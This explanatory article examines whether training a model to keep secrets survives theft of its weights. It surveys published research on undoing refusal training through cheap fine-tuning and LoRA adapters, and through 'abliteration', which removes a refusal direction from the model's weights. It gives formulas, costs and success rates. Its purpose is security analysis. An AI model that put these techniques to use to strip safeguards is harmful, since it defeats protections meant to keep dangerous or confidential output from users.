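# Does training a language model to keep secrets protect them once its weights are stolen?

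## What is trained-in confidentiality, and what changes when someone holds the weights?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model, inspect it and alter it. Companies that sell access to their strongest models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions. They also train the models to withhold some information, such as answers to dangerous requests. The same kind of training can cover facts that a company wants to keep private. Trained-in confidentiality means that a model has learned some information and further training (non-disclosure training) has taught it not to reveal that information.

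Suppose a laboratory builds a model for its own researchers. It trains the model on its code, experiment notes and training recipes (records of which data went into each run, in what proportions, and what the team tried and gave up). This makes the model a much better research assistant. The laboratory does not want the recipes to come up in a conversation with a contractor, so it trains the model to decline questions about them, but someone later copies the weights.

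The worry about the contractor is reasonable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study that draws on 20 experts, mostly in security, lists coding assistants among the ways a company's methods can leak. An assistant that has learned from a whole codebase may reproduce sensitive code for a user who isn't allowed to open the files.

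Theft of the weights is more serious when they also contain the laboratory's methods, as they do in the example, because a single theft may then deliver both. Weights, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put it, give a thief one working model at once, whereas a method carries over to every later model the thief trains. They illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen that method before publication would have gained no model, but could have improved each model they built afterwards.

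As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of this kind, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which also warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) judges that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

### How close the example is to practice

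Google has done something like the first half of trained-in confidentiality, which is training a model on private information. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* describes training coding models on logs of the company's engineering work, including fine-grained edits, build results and code reviews. Benzinga's *Google Quietly Integrates AI Model 'Goose' To Enhance Code Writing Efficiency* relays a Business Insider report on an internal model that drew on 25 years of Google's engineering expertise and could answer staff questions about the company's technologies.

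In April 2026 the news outlet The Information reported that Google was relying more on models trained on its internal code, and that it could not release them. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* says this is because Google's code bears little resemblance to public code, while heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* says it is because the models contain trade secrets. If heise online is right, Google protects those secrets by keeping the models in-house. Neither The Decoder nor Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026), which relays the same story, mentions training these models to withhold what they learned.

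No laboratory seems to have stated publicly that it trains internal models not to disclose its methods, though some may do so without announcing it. All the evidence on whether such training would survive theft comes by analogy from chat models that refuse dangerous requests, research models that experimenters trained to keep a secret, and open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) with political censorship trained in. The analogy is decent for the trained silence, since a developer would probably use the same training methods for all of them. It is weaker for the knowledge being protected, because chat models often refuse to give information that anyone can look up elsewhere, whereas the laboratory's methods exist nowhere else.

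### How the knowledge gets in and the silence goes on top

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training process then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that really did come next would have received a higher probability. Over a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it lowers the quantity

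$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

Suppose the experiment notes record that the team dropped web-forum text from its data after the third run. To predict that sentence well, along with the code comments and later notes that depend on it, the model needs weights that link "dropped" and "third run" to "forum text". The file need not contain a copy of the sentence. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes what the weights hold as a "lossy, biased compression of the training data". This compression tends to preserve a fact that recurs in hundreds of documents but often loses a number that appears once in one notebook.

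Lin distinguishes this memory in the weights from the model's current input and from outside stores, such as document collections that a product searches for text to paste into the conversation. If the laboratory had kept its recipes only in such a store, behind its usual access controls, a thief with just the weights would not have them.

After pretraining comes fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. Developers use it to turn a continuer of text into an assistant. They also settle on a chat template, a set of special markers that tell the model which text is the user's and which is its own, and the examples follow that format. For non-disclosure training the laboratory could write many questions about its recipes, pair each one with a response that declines, and train the model on the pairs. With a question $q$ and a desired response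 $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the training now lowers

$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This number falls as the model becomes more likely to decline such questions. The sum has no term for whether the weights still encode the fact about forum text, and the laboratory wouldn't want one, because it built the model to use that fact when planning the next run. The knowledge stays in place by design, and the training changes what the model does with it when asked.

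Removing a model's trained-in silence may have side effects, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin counts the belief that the silence can be removed cleanly among the six misconceptions. Removal may still be possible, at least in part. Lin describes the political censorship in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, as a "substantial but partly editable component of the learned policy".

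### Four ways of not telling

Non-disclosure training can aim at different behaviour. Imagine that someone asks the laboratory's model which data the team dropped.

- **Refusal:** the response declines the request, for instance by calling the laboratory's data choices confidential.
- **Deflection:** the response moves to something nearby and harmless, such as a summary of published work on data filtering.
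- **Denial:** the response claims that the model has no information about the laboratory's runs.
- **False answer:** the response names some other source, one that the team in fact kept.

A refusal reveals that there is something to look for, and deflection does so less clearly. Denial is harder to deal with because a model that never saw the notes would give the same answer. A false answer could cost a thief money if they based a training run on it.

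The laboratory pays for the stronger forms too. Its own researchers would get the denials and the false answers along with everyone else, unless the training makes an exception for them. A model cannot see who is typing. It has only the tokens, so any exception has to hang on something in the text, such as a line identifying an authorised user, and a thief who runs the model writes that text themselves. (A secret passphrase would be different, so long as the thief did not have it.)

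### Protections in the service and in the weights

While the laboratory runs the model, non-disclosure training is one of several protections. Most of the others are separate software on the laboratory's servers or procedures its staff follow, so a copy of the weights does not include them.

| Protection | While the laboratory runs the model | Once someone else holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before each conversation) | Tells the model what to discuss and with whom | The holder writes a new one or leaves it out |
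| Input and output filters | Separate programs block certain questions and answers | Absent |
| Logging | Staff can notice a run of suspicious questions | Nobody at the laboratory sees the questions |
| Rate limits | Cap the number of questions per user | The holder's hardware sets the only cap |
| Account bans | Cut off a user who keeps trying | There is no account to close |
| Non-disclosure training | Makes refusal, deflection, denial or a false answer likely | Still present, in a copy that the holder can alter |

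Only the last row of the table still applies after the weights are stolen. Open-weight models give everyone the access a thief would have, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names the two consequences in its headline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that stolen weights pose similar risks to open ones, "potentially without any of the mitigations". It adds that a thief would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that keeps a developer careful.

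### What the holder gains

A holder is anyone who has a full copy of the weights outside the developer's supervision. Holders range from amateurs to states, but even one with little money has several advantages that none of the developer's customers have.

The first change is that someone who holds the weights can question the model in private and for as long as they like. Suppose that one phrasing in twenty gets the model to reveal a secret. On the laboratory's service, where staff might close an account after three suspicious questions, the chance that at least one of the three works is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. Someone with the weights who tries fifty phrasings has a chance of $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%, and can go on to try five hundred. These numbers are invented, and real attempts would not be independent, so the true gain is probably smaller. Still, a safeguard that is unlikely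 to fail on any one try loses much of its value when each try takes almost no effort.

The holder also controls every token in the model's context. A service normally applies the chat template, so a customer fills in only the user's part. A holder can change or omit the template's markers, or write into the part reserved for the model's response. Fine-tuning trained the model to keep the secret in one particular format, and it may not do so as reliably in others.

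As a model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. A customer sees only the finished answer, but someone who holds the weights can record the activations while the model handles a question it refuses, compare them with those for a question it answers, and change them partway through the computation.

Perhaps most important, the holder can train the model further, which is how the laboratory taught it to keep secrets. If a round of fine-tuning leaves the model writing nonsense, the holder can delete the result and start again from the original file, having lost little beyond computing time. The laboratory cannot patch the stolen copy because it no longer controls it.

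Someone who holds the weights may be able to learn some of the laboratory's methods without asking the model anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. For instance, the sizes and arrangement of the weight matrices show much of the model's architecture, and training the model in what to say doesn't change that. The work the model does for the holder may reveal more. If the holder asks for a plan for a training run and the plan leaves out forum text, the model has revealed part of the laboratory's recipe while keeping to the letter of its training.

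### Removing the silence and getting the knowledge

Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show knowledge or ability that it does not show by default. (Intelligence services, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, use it to mean drawing secrets out of people in conversation.) For the laboratory's model, elicitation involves two separate questions. Can someone who holds the weights remove the trained-in silence? If so, does the knowledge then appear in the model's output?

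A model that has stopped refusing can still be of little use to the holder. It may answer the question about dropped data fluently but wrongly, because compression lost the detail, the holder's changes damaged the model, or the laboratory trained in a false answer that remained after the refusals were gone. Conversely, a model that still refuses every direct question may reveal the recipe in the code it writes. A study that counts only how often a model refuses therefore helps show whether the model is still willing to withhold answers, but provides little evidence about whether the holder can recover the secret.

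The second is also much easier to settle in an experiment than after a theft. Experimenters can check the model's answer because they chose the secret or can look the fact up. The person who copied the laboratory's weights has nothing to check it against, and a confident answer about forum text reads the same whether the model learned it from the experiment notes or guessed.

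## How can a little further training undo a refusal?

The laboratory's non-disclosure training raised the probability of a response that declines to answer. Someone who holds the weights can use the same formula to raise the probability of a response that answers the question.

Training proceeds in gradient steps. In each step a program runs some examples through the model and works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss (the quantity that training reduces). It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

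$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

A simplified example shows why this can be quick. Suppose the model can only refuse or answer, and a single number $z$ sets the probability of answering, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A model that refuses 98% of the time has $z \approx -3.9$. If the holder trains it to answer, the loss is $-\log p$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is $-(1-p)$, or $-0.98$, which is almost as steep as it can get. Each training step therefore changes $z$ most when the model refuses most firmly, and the steps shrink only once the model has started to comply. To get from 98% refusing to 98% answering, $z$ has to rise by about 7.8. In a real model, refusal depends on many tokens and billions of weights, but the gradient behaves similarly.

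The holder also has little to teach the model. Pretraining has already given it knowledge, fluency and apparently most of the ability to tell a dangerous request from an ordinary one. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Its score was how often it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.946 to 0.976 on models with refusal training, and 0.907 to 0.944 on the pretrained versions of those models, which had none. A classifier that only counts words scores about 0.84, so part of the probe's success comes from vocabulary. Refusal training seems mostly to have attached a new response to a distinction the model could already make.

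This would also explain why training on a handful of examples affects how the model responds to other requests. If refusals of very different requests all depend on the same internal distinction, then training that weakens the link between that distinction and refusal in ten cases weakens it in the others too.

The holder of the weights doesn't have to reverse the laboratory's changes to remove a refusal. Lee and colleagues removed the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and found they could restore them by copying in the original model's activations at a layer partway up. They then repeated the attack with every layer up to that depth locked, 18 of the model's 32. Training on a hundred harmful examples still removed the refusals by changing the layers above.

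### How few numbers have to change

Fine-tuning can adjust every weight, but a cheaper method leaves them all fixed and trains a small addition. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. The width of $B$, which is also the height of $A$, is the adapter's rank. Take a matrix of 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which holds 67,108,864 numbers. At rank 16, $B$ has 8,192 × 16 numbers and $A$ has 16 × 8,192, so together they have 262,144, or about 0.4% of the original. $B$ starts out filled with zeros, which means that the adapter at first changes nothing, and training then builds up the difference.

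The product $BA$ is as large as $W$, but it can alter the matrix's output only along 16 directions. This restriction is severe when the model has to learn something complicated, but mild when it only has to reverse a general tendency. Lee and colleagues removed models' refusals by briefly fine-tuning some of the weights, then deleted the two strongest directions from the resulting change. Refusals returned in four models, so in those cases much of what had undone them lay in two directions. But on Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary variations in the training weakened this repair, and an attacker who deliberately spread the change over more directions defeated it.

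### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tried this on Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model at the time. They didn't have GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights, so they uploaded examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, as any customer could, and OpenAI's system did the training.

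Their examples paired harmful requests with responses that complied, and the model went through each set five times. They then tested it on 330 other requests, 30 in each of 11 prohibited categories. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, rated every response from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the share of responses with the worst rating.

| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
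|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example version cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps on the Llama model. Qi and colleagues contrast those ten examples with the thousands or millions used in safety training, and conclude that such training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". That seems right as a description of how easily the behaviour reverses, but they inferred it from outputs and did not look at what had changed inside the model.

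In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) had all 70 billion weights of the largest Llama 2 chat model, as a holder would, and used adapters to alter it. Their budget of under $200 covered generating the training examples and renting one GPU (the kind of processor that runs AI models). The share of 783 harmful requests that the model refused fell from 95% (744 requests) to 0.6% (5 requests). Software counted the refusals by looking for stock phrases, and a person then read every response from the altered model to catch any refusals the software had missed.

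They also checked whether the adapter had damaged the model's abilities, and found no measurable loss on two tests. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, went from 0.82 to 0.83.

Costs then fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training of Llama 3 8B for under $0.50, and of the 70-billion version for under $2.50 in 45 minutes. It estimates that the GPU time for this kind of removal fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024. The resulting adapter was under 100 megabytes, and anyone with a copy of the same model could attach it. If a model were stolen, one competent person could therefore remove its safety training for everyone who later received the file.

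### Newer models

More careful tests have found the same weakness in more recent models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families by nine methods. For each pairing of model and method, they searched through 40 training configurations and kept the most damaging one that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, by no more than a tenth. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores a response from 0 to 1 on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, including five that researchers had trained to resist such changes.

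Training adapters gave an average score of 0.81, almost as high as the 0.82 from training all the weights. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test with 64 harmful examples. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. The laboratory's internal model would probably be much bigger than any of these, so applying the result to it involves some extrapolation, but nothing in the trend suggests that its size would protect it.

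Lee and colleagues further trained six models from four families on 5 to 100 harmful examples. The number needed to undo refusal varied by model, but 100 examples cut the refusal rate of all six from at least 91% to near zero.

The evidence is more mixed on whether removing refusals makes a model's answers worse. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which covers Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models, found that fine-tuning away the safeguards can lower the quality of responses. Hossain and colleagues found an extreme case when they stopped limiting how much ability a model could lose. The configuration that maximised Qwen3-8B's harm score also cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Lermen and colleagues' result therefore shows that someone can remove refusals and keep general ability, but not that this happens by default.

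The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users of open-weight models lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. A thief who has gone to the trouble of stealing a laboratory's weights has the incentive, and at these prices could probably hire someone with the skill.

### Harmless data weakens refusals too

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary questions and answers. One pass through Alpaca raised the share of worst-rated responses from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model. Dolly had slightly smaller effects. These increases were much smaller than those from ten harmful examples, but nobody had chosen any of this data to undo refusals.

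Later studies also found this effect, but they differ on its size. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on the same two collections, five times each with different random seeds (the starting numbers that determine the random parts of training), and examined 150 versions. Harmful compliance rose in every case. But after four passes through the same data, one model complied with 73% of harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another, so a team that ran the training only once could have reported either figure.

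In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, some of the same researchers later found a less worrying pattern (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets. Harm scores generally rose during the first pass or two through the data and then fell back. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and a smaller Qwen model was safer. Only the smallest Llama model got worse on average. A developer would most likely keep the version from the end of training, since it also tended to be the most accurate.

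Part of the disagreement comes from how responses are scored. Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed that models trained on multiple-choice questions had begun to answer dangerous requests with a single letter too. The program they used as a judge marked many of those letters as unsafe. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that searching for stock refusal phrases misses refusals in fine-tuned models, depending on how each model words them. The paper uses a separate language model as judge and repeats the training with five seeds. It also tests 350 harmless requests alongside 420 harmful ones, so that a model that refuses everything does not pass for a safe one. Lee and colleagues compared a phrase matcher with a harm classifier on about 91,000 responses and found that the two disagreed on roughly one in ten, mostly where a response contained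 no recognisable refusal but was harmless anyway.

The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than any particular estimate of its size. But in the deliberate attacks, where a person read the responses, refusals fell from 95% to 0.6%, a drop far too large for random seeds or scoring to explain.

### Why harmless data has this effect

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even training on an unrelated subject such as arithmetic can undo refusals. The slopes of the loss change as the weights move, and this curvature bends the path of training towards the directions on which refusal depends. Only the first steps should miss those directions, because two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to right angles.

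A model may lose its refusals abruptly as its weights change. Peng, Chen and colleagues (*Navigating the Safety Landscape*, 2024) added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open models. Refusals held steady up to a certain size and then collapsed almost at once, whereas general ability declined gradually. They call the region where refusals hold a "safety basin" and describe fine-tuning as dragging the model out of it.

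A model sometimes refuses a harmless question because its wording resembles a dangerous one. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that training a model to answer such questions teaches it to switch from refusing to answering, and that this switch can carry over to dangerous requests. They compared two sets of harmless questions that Llama-3.1-8B initially refused at almost the same rate, 94% and 91%. In the first set, a superficial cue distinguished the training questions, so the model could learn to disregard the cue and keep its other refusals. After training, it complied with 5% of harmful requests. The second set had no such cue, and compliance reached 69%. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition was run only once and compliance was measured by checking for refusal phrases, but the gap is very wide.

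Researchers have also looked for where in the model the damage occurs. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) concludes that the model's internal representation of danger survives fine-tuning on harmless data, but that its connection to the output breaks in the late layers. It rejects an older theory that the damage comes from a few training examples whose gradients conflict with safety, because examples with the most conflict, the least conflict and a random mixture all did comparable damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which studied training on ten harmful examples, describes the internal structures behind refusal as displaced.

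Lee and colleagues' measurements on harmful data suggest how survival and displacement could both be true. They applied the original models' probe unchanged to the altered models. It still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, scoring 0.75 to 0.995. But with its old cut-off, it sorted at most 60% of requests correctly in 49 of 72 tests. The requests' scores had shifted together, which kept their order but left the cut-off in the wrong place.

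None of these explanations is settled yet, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists others, including an "elasticity" that pulls a model back towards what it learned in its much larger pretraining. One of Fraser and colleagues' experiments is consistent with several of them. A model trained on its own answers to harmless questions lost far less safety than one trained on human-written answers to the same questions. Wang and colleagues could say that this is because the model's own answers contain no switch from refusing to complying. But training a model on its own output should also change its weights very little, so the basin and curvature explanations fit the result equally well.

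Under any of these explanations, a thief who fine-tunes the stolen model on their own code, just to get a good coding assistant, may unintentionally weaken its refusal to reveal secrets. The laboratory may also do this when it updates the model.

### From harmful requests to guarded facts

The mechanism carries over most directly to secret-keeping, because the loss does not depend on why the laboratory wanted a refusal. Questions about recipes paired with polite refusals are the same sort of training data as dangerous requests paired with polite refusals. An adapter also leaves $W$ unchanged, so the facts that $W$ encodes are still in the file, and someone who has the weights and dislikes the result can detach the adapter and train another.

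The training examples are harder to get. Qi and colleagues, and everyone after them who trained on harmful data, had responses of the kind they wanted the model to produce. The holder of the laboratory's model does not know which data the team dropped, so they have no correct answers to train on. They could make up answers, but training on those would make the model more likely to invent answers confidently. Otherwise they have to train on other material, such as the general honesty data that researchers have tried on politically censored models, and hope that the effect spreads to the recipes.

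There is some evidence that training away other refusals might also remove a model's refusal to reveal secrets. Lermen and colleagues tested their altered model on 103 copyright requests, a category missing from their training examples. Their percentages imply that it refused only about a dozen, and they report that the loss of refusals had spread to this category. Copyright is closer to confidentiality than most of their other categories, since the reason for refusing is that the material belongs to someone. Wang and colleagues also found an effect that spread from harmless questions to dangerous ones.

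But the same shortcut could also help keep the laboratory's secrets. A model can learn to change its behaviour for one recognisable kind of request and keep it for others. Safety training covers a broad range of requests, while the laboratory's rule might cover one project with its own names and jargon. If the model learned that rule separately, weakening its refusals of dangerous requests may leave the rule intact. These experiments don't show how often that would happen.

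These experiments also begin with models that openly refuse to answer. If the laboratory had trained its model to deny knowing anything or to give false answers, there would be no refusals to count and no obvious behaviour to reverse. Password-locked models, which researchers trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, are closer to that case.

Success is also harder to recognise. StrongREJECT scores a response on whether it complies and on how specific and convincing it is, and a fabricated training recipe could do well on all three. Hossain and colleagues could try 40 configurations and keep the best one because they had a score to compare them by. A holder of the weights who tries 40 gets up to 40 different accounts of the dropped data. They can discard incoherent models, and perhaps those that get the laboratory's published facts wrong, but neither check identifies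 the true account among the rest.

Damage to the model from fine-tuning matters more for secrets than for harmful requests. Lermen and colleagues showed that exam-style academic knowledge can survive fine-tuning, but such knowledge usually appears in many documents. A number that appeared once in an experiment notebook is probably stored less robustly. Fine-tuning might erase it while leaving the MMLU score unchanged, a possibility these studies did not test.

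## Can refusal be cut out of a model without retraining it?

Directional ablation needs only questions, so the holder can use it without having correct answers to train on. The holder collects some questions that the model refuses and some that it answers, runs both sets through the model, and averages the activations for each set. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction. Many models stop refusing once the holder removes this direction from their activations. This edit is also called abliteration, from "ablation" and "obliteration".

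### The geometry of the edit

For each token it processes, a model keeps a running list of a few thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result. Geometrically, the list is a vector, an arrow in a space with a few thousand dimensions. Suppose the arrows for refused requests cluster around an average $\mu_{\text{refused}}$ and those for answered requests around $\mu_{\text{answered}}$. The refusal direction points from the second average to the first, scaled to length 1:

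$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}} \rVert}$$

To remove it from an activation $x$, a program works out how far $x$ extends along $r$, which is the dot product $r \cdot x$, and subtracts that much of $r$:

$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x)$$

In two dimensions, let $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, whose length is 1, and $x = (5, 0)$. Then $r \cdot x = 0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 0 = 3$, and the part of $x$ that lies along $r$ is $3r = (1.8, 2.4)$. Subtracting it gives

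$$x' = (5, 0) - (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, -2.4).$$

The edited vector $x'$ has no component along $r$, since $0.6 \times 3.2 - 0.8 \times 2.4 = 0$. Its component along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $r$, is still 4. In a real model, the edit removes the component along one direction out of thousands and leaves the others unchanged at that point in the computation.

Doing this while the model runs requires software that steps in at every layer and every token. The holder can get the same result by editing the weights once. The residual stream is a sum of vectors that certain weight matrices write into it. If none of those vectors has a component along $r$, their sum has none either. A matrix $W$ that receives an input $h$ writes $Wh$, and removing $r$ from that gives

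$$Wh - r\,(r^{\mathsf T} W h) = (W - r\,r^{\mathsf T} W)\,h.$$

Replacing $W$ with $W' = W - r\,r^{\mathsf T} W$ therefore has the same effect for every input. The calculation above is applied to each column of $W$, so a column $(5, 0)$ becomes $(3.2, -2.4)$. The matrix subtracted from $W$ is the column $r$ multiplied by the row $r^{\mathsf T} W$, so the change is in effect a rank-1 adapter made without training.

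### The original experiments

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced this way of removing refusals in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They tried it on 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights.

For each model, they averaged the activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The averages vary by layer and across the few template tokens that follow the request, so each model yielded many candidate directions. They tested the candidates on another 64 requests and kept the one that best controlled refusal without changing much else.

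Before the edit, the models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer reduced refusals and led the models to give unsafe answers. When Arditi and colleagues instead added the direction to the activations for 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse those. Gemma 7B, a Google model, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. This reverse test rules out the explanation that removing the direction only damages something refusal needs.

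They then compared the edited weights with other ways of bypassing refusal on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The edited 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and to 79.9% without it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. Three Qwen models scored between 75% and 84% with or without the system prompt. Someone with stolen weights can leave the system prompt out, so the higher figures are the relevant ones.

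Such a small change is enough because refusal is a late addition, which someone can remove without disturbing the underlying distinctions, as Lee and colleagues' probes also suggested. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developer has published versions from many stages of training. After pretraining, the model's representation of moral content was almost complete, but the refusal direction barely existed. The closest match in the pretrained model had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero, while the model's accuracy on moral judgements stayed about the same (0.73 against 0.75).

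### When one direction is not enough

Refusal has not always been so easy to remove from larger and newer models. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, edited Qwen3 models of four sizes. Winninger trained a classifier, rather than subtracting averages, to tell harmful from harmless requests by their activations, then found the directions along which the classifier's output changed fastest. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which the Qwen3 model both agreed to help and supplied harmful information, as judged by another model.

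| Model | Unedited | 1 direction removed | 3 removed | 5 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Arditi and colleagues' averaged direction did no better on the two largest models, at 7% and 6%. Removing up to ten random directions did not change how often those models refused, so general disruption does not explain the gains in the table.

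The result for the 14-billion-parameter model could mean that bigger models spread refusal over more than five directions, or that the method is worse at finding the directions in bigger models. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because Winninger reports a drop in that model's MMLU score and cannot yet explain it.

*WRDO* (Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Removing one averaged direction at ordinary strength from Qwen3-8B-Base, a relative of the 8-billion-parameter model in the table, produced unsafe answers to between 11% and 44% of harmful requests, depending on which of three judges scored them. Tripling the strength raised the range to 80% to 91%. At that strength, a vector that extended 3 units along $r$ ends up extending 6 units the opposite way, so the edit pushes the model away from refusing instead of only removing the push towards refusal.

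Evseev and colleagues did even better by building the direction differently. They computed a direction for each harmful request and searched for the mixture that removed the most refusals, whereas a plain average gives every request equal weight. At ordinary strength, the mixture reached 87% to 94%. It is still only one direction per layer, so when removing a single direction fails, the cause may be a poor estimate of that direction or too weak an edit, rather than refusal occupying many dimensions.

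Reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, also complicate the edit. An ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse before the first word of its response. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four reasoning models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers to the same request in general, so at least part of the decision forms while the model reasons. Removing a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and reduced their reasoning ability.

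Whether ablation works also depends on where it is applied. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the output of only one layer of OLMo-3, the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62% to 78%. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused. Removing the direction permanently, by editing the weights, eliminated refusals in the same model, so a failed ablation is weak evidence that a model resists ablation.

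### Are newer models harder to edit?

Model developers know about abliteration and might have made newer models harder to edit. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) is an editing method whose developer says that removing directions works on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones. Young (2026) tested this in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family.

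Young edited all ten models with Heretic, an open-source tool that automates the process. Three methods removed directions. One removed the plain averaged direction, another removed a refined version that leaves alone what harmful and harmless requests have in common, and the third removed four directions. Young also used a fourth method of this type on the smallest pair. ARA instead uses an optimiser to search for a rank-50 change to each matrix it edits. The change is meant to make the matrix's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones, without changing the latter.

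Young tried each method 100 times on each model, with the same limit on how much the first word of the model's harmless answers could shift. Young kept the attempt that left the fewest stock refusal phrases on a practice set, then gave the edited model 972 other harmful prompts and used WildGuard, an automatic classifier, to identify refusals. In the table, a positive difference means that the newer model refused more often than the older one, by that many percentage points. The last column shows the newer model's refusal rate after the most effective method was applied.

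| Older → newer release | Unedited | After removing directions (average) | After ARA | Lowest rate in newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 18.0% |

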